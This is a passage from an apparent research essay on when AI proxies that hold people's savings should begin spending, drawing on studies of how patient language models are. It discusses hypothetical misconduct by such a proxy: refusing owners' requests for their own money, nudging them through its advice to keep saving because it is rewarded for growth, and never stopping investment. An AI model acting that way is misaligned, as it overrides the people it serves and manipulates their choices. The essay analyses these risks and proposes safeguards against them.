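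A fixed date is the hardest rule for a proxy to evade, because anyone can see that the date has passed. It requires no forecasts once someone has chosen it, but choosing it is difficult. In this scenario, a date 35 years too early loses 74% of the expected good, while one 40 years too late loses 18%. That comparison favours late dates, but it leaves out the people who would die waiting.

Under the request rule, the proxy must know who is entitled to ask and whether they are asking freely. The proxy doesn't need to forecast returns, but the people need a forecast to choose a good time to ask. They get 371 units of good if they ask in year 5 and nothing if they never ask.

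It is also unclear whose request counts. In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano wrote that an AI serving a person's preferences usually means, for him, serving what she would want after reflection. The commenter riceissa objected that people often disagree with what they would think after reflection, so an AI that followed their reflective wishes would probably leave them unhappy now. Christiano replied that reflection is the best available way to capture what a person really wants, though any particular process of reflection could fail, for example by making her more selfish.

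This difference could be decisive for a proxy. If a woman asks for her money and the proxy predicts that on reflection she would rather keep saving, it could refuse her for decades while claiming to serve her. The request rule would then depend on the proxy's judgement. A safer version of the rule would have the proxy follow her actual request and use its prediction only to advise her.

### What a donor's fund leaves out

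A patient donor usually gives to strangers, none of whom is waiting for her money, but an AI proxy represents living people who have needs now. Someone who can't afford medicine this year does not recover the loss when the proxy later has 158 times as much to spend. Tannira and Bettencourt note that their rule breaks down when a person cannot cut her consumption any further, and that taking a smaller sum now can then be the sensible choice.

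A proxy can meet basic needs without losing much growth if it spends a fixed amount each year. Suppose it spends 1 unit of good a year, which is 1% of its starting stock. After 60 years its stock is only about 5% smaller than if it had spent nothing, compared with 45% smaller if it spends 1% of its current stock each year. Spending a fixed 5 units a year reduces the final stock by about 27%. The spending that matters most therefore reduces the final stock relatively little, as long as returns in the first ten years really are high.

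Many of the people a proxy holds money for will die before it begins to spend. A proxy that accumulates for 60 years would pay a 40-year-old when she is 100. If she wants the money for herself, she has to add her chance of dying to the 1% risk of loss. With a 5% return, waiting stops being worthwhile for her once her chance of dying each year exceeds about 4%, which happens in old age. After her death, the proxy needs to know who inherits her right to request money. By year 60, most requests would come from people who had no say in setting up the proxy.

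The people a proxy represents will also disagree about how fast to spend. Suppose half would spend 1% of the stock a year and half would spend 6%. A compromise rate of 3.5% would suit neither group. If the proxy instead divides the stock and lets each half follow its own rate, the combined rate starts at 3.5% and falls to about 2.3% after 20 years and 1.4% after 50, because the patient half comes to own most of what is left. This works for money that people spend on themselves. If they want to fund the same public good, they face Trammell's problem, in which the impatient spend first and leave the patient to pay later.

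Unlike a fund, an AI proxy may advise the people whose requests it is waiting for. If their yearly chance of asking for the money falls from 10% to 2% because the proxy keeps recommending patience, the average wait rises from 10 years to 50. Training could cause this without anyone intending it. If a system is rewarded for the size of the stock, conversations that end in a withdrawal lower its reward, and training could gradually make them rarer. One protection is to let a separate system, or a person with no interest in the size of the stock, ask people what they want.

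A proxy rewarded for growth may also never stop investing. In the scenario, each year it survives after year 60 still adds 0.5% to its stock, so its reward keeps rising while the expected good keeps falling. After another century, a surviving stock is 65% larger, but the expected good is about 40% lower. Human managers have a similar reason to keep a fund open, but they eventually retire. The tests of goal drift suggest that an agent that has long been making money may be slow to sell its investments. Rewarding the proxy for spending would lead it to spend too early, so the system that manages the investments probably should not decide when to start spending.

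Combining the rules deals with some of these problems. The proxy could make fixed payments for basic needs from the start and invest the rest. Every ten years, an independent reviewer could apply the one-year test and the people represented could vote on whether to continue investing. Conversion would begin unless they voted to continue, so forgetting to hold a vote would lead to spending instead of endless saving. But a missed vote in year 10 would leave 1,379 units of good instead of an expected 8,650, so the people would need clear warnings before each vote.

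### Who should choose the discount rate

Tannira and Bettencourt list several reasons for discounting. A proxy can forecast the risk of loss and the rise in prices or incomes, and people can later check those forecasts against what happened. The remaining reason is impatience, and no later event will show whether the proxy gave it the right weight.

In the scenario, the conversion date depends heavily on that weight. With a pure time preference of 3% a year, the date stays at year 60, because 3% plus the 1% risk is still below the 5% return. With 4.5%, it moves to year 10. People who die between those dates gain from converting early, and most of those born after year 10 gain from waiting. Even an AI that could forecast returns perfectly would have to decide how to weigh one group against the other, so the choice of rate is a moral one.

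The people an AI proxy represents have the best claim to choose its pure time preference, since they own the resources and go without while the proxy waits. The developer has a much weaker claim, because it may earn more when stocks stay large and its default could apply to millions of people at once. But the people represented also have a stake in the answer, and later generations have no vote. A person can reasonably decide how much her own old age counts against this year, but it is harder to see why she should decide that her great-grandchild counts for less. One solution is to let people choose a pure time preference for the resources they mean to use themselves, and to use none for those they hold for later generations.

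The proxy should not infer its discount rate from how people behave. Suppose a man takes $100 today instead of $105 in a year. He may be impatient, or he may think there is a 5% chance that the later payment will never arrive. Tannira and Bettencourt argue that much of what looks like impatience, including among poor people, can be a sensible response to real risks. If the man's money is much safer with the proxy, the proxy's rate should reflect the lower risk, because a 5% rate would make it spend too early.

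If nobody chooses when an AI proxy should begin to spend, the timing will depend on the model's own tendencies. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that models have such tendencies about risk. They asked twelve models to choose between investments described only by their average return and how much that return varies. When the instructions left the choice open, every model avoided risk, but how strongly depended on which company had made the model. Adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. They also trained an open model to match risk attitudes set in advance. If the same method works for time preference, people could choose a discount rate and have a developer build it in, though the developer could also build in a rate that those people had not chosen.

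### How patient language models are

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 Americans how many tokens they would need in 60 days to give up 150 tokens in 30 days. The average answer was about 300. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose for a human user, its answer was about 175. The model's answer was much more patient than the people's, but 17% for a month's wait is still far more than any ordinary investment pays. The 150 tokens were worth 15 cents, and choices about such small sums are a poor guide to how anyone would handle a lifetime's savings.

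Other experiments find patient models. *Artificial Finance (2025)* compared seven models with people in 53 countries and found the models near the patient end of the range. Several gave answers that implied they valued later money more than the same sum sooner. But in *Sparks of Rationality (2026)*, models did not always respond to rewards in an orderly way. They chose between money today and a larger sum later, and after researchers steered them towards sadness, several did not consistently wait more often as the reward for waiting rose.

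A model's patience is also hard to change by instruction. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models choices between amounts of about 20 cents at different times over a few weeks, and told them to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini changed their choices by nearly as much as the test allowed. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future. None changed its choices based on whether the user lived in Iran, the United States or Europe. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a person who gives her proxy a discount rate should still test whether its choices change.

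In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to that of people who die before conversion. They offered 30 models $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and set a deadline of one to five years. Only the smaller payment could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the larger one about half the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models, including Claude models and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and the smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. A proxy that made Qwen's mistake would keep saving money for someone who would die before they could spend it.

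Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed Qwen's patience directly. They added a signal to its internal calculations, which raised the odds of it favouring the long term over the short term by a factor of about 3.4. A stronger signal made the model's writing worse. If the method works on larger models, a developer could use it to correct a proxy that had become too patient. Users would not see the change, so they would need some way to check it.

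The closest experiment to delegated saving is *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to as late as 89. The researchers first asked 1,000 Americans to write messages seeking advice on spending and investing. For each simulated year, they put a person's age, income and savings into one of these messages, sent it to GPT-5.2, and had a second model turn the advice into amounts to spend and save. The simulated person followed the advice, and chance determined her next year's income and returns.

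Much of the advice was good. Nearly everyone who followed it had savings of more than $10,000 by the age of 30, while more than a fifth of real respondents in every age group had less than that. But it was extremely patient. To make a standard model of saving match the advice, Choukhmane and colleagues had to assume that people value next year's consumption 3.4% more than this year's. In retirement, more than 98% of recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, while people in the standard model almost always withdrew more. When a simulated person lost her job and about half her income, GPT-5.2 told her to cut her spending by a similar proportion, even if she had enough savings to avoid the cut.

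Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, gave similar results. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the advice may allow for people saving less than they are told to, which would make it sensible for a human reader. A proxy that acts on its own conclusions would not need to make that allowance. A detailed prompt that explained the person's finances and asked for professional advice lowered the implied weight on next year from 1.034 to 0.990, equivalent to a pure time preference of about 1% a year.

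In the scenario, this difference decides whether the proxy ever spends. After year 60, waiting another year multiplies the value of the stock by 1.005 × 0.99 × 1.034 = 1.029 if the proxy gives the future the weight implied by GPT-5.2's ordinary advice, so it would wait forever. With the weight from the detailed prompt, the figure is 0.985 and it would convert in year 60. This calculation applies a rate estimated from household advice to a very different decision, and each yearly query in the simulation started without memory of the previous one. Still, someone who sends a proxy an ordinary message asking it to manage her savings, without naming a rate, could end up with one that never pays out.

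People might not notice that a proxy is more or less patient than they are. When participants in an experiment by He and colleagues predicted how many tokens GPT-4o would ask for, their average guess was 282, close to their own 300 and far from the model's 175. More patient participants expected the model to be more patient, and experience with AI did not noticeably improve the predictions. In the paper's theoretical model, people who make this mistake delegate too many decisions, and a modest improvement in the AI can leave them worse off because they then delegate choices they would still make better themselves. People who rely on a proxy would therefore need to see figures for when it expects to start spending and what discount rate it uses.
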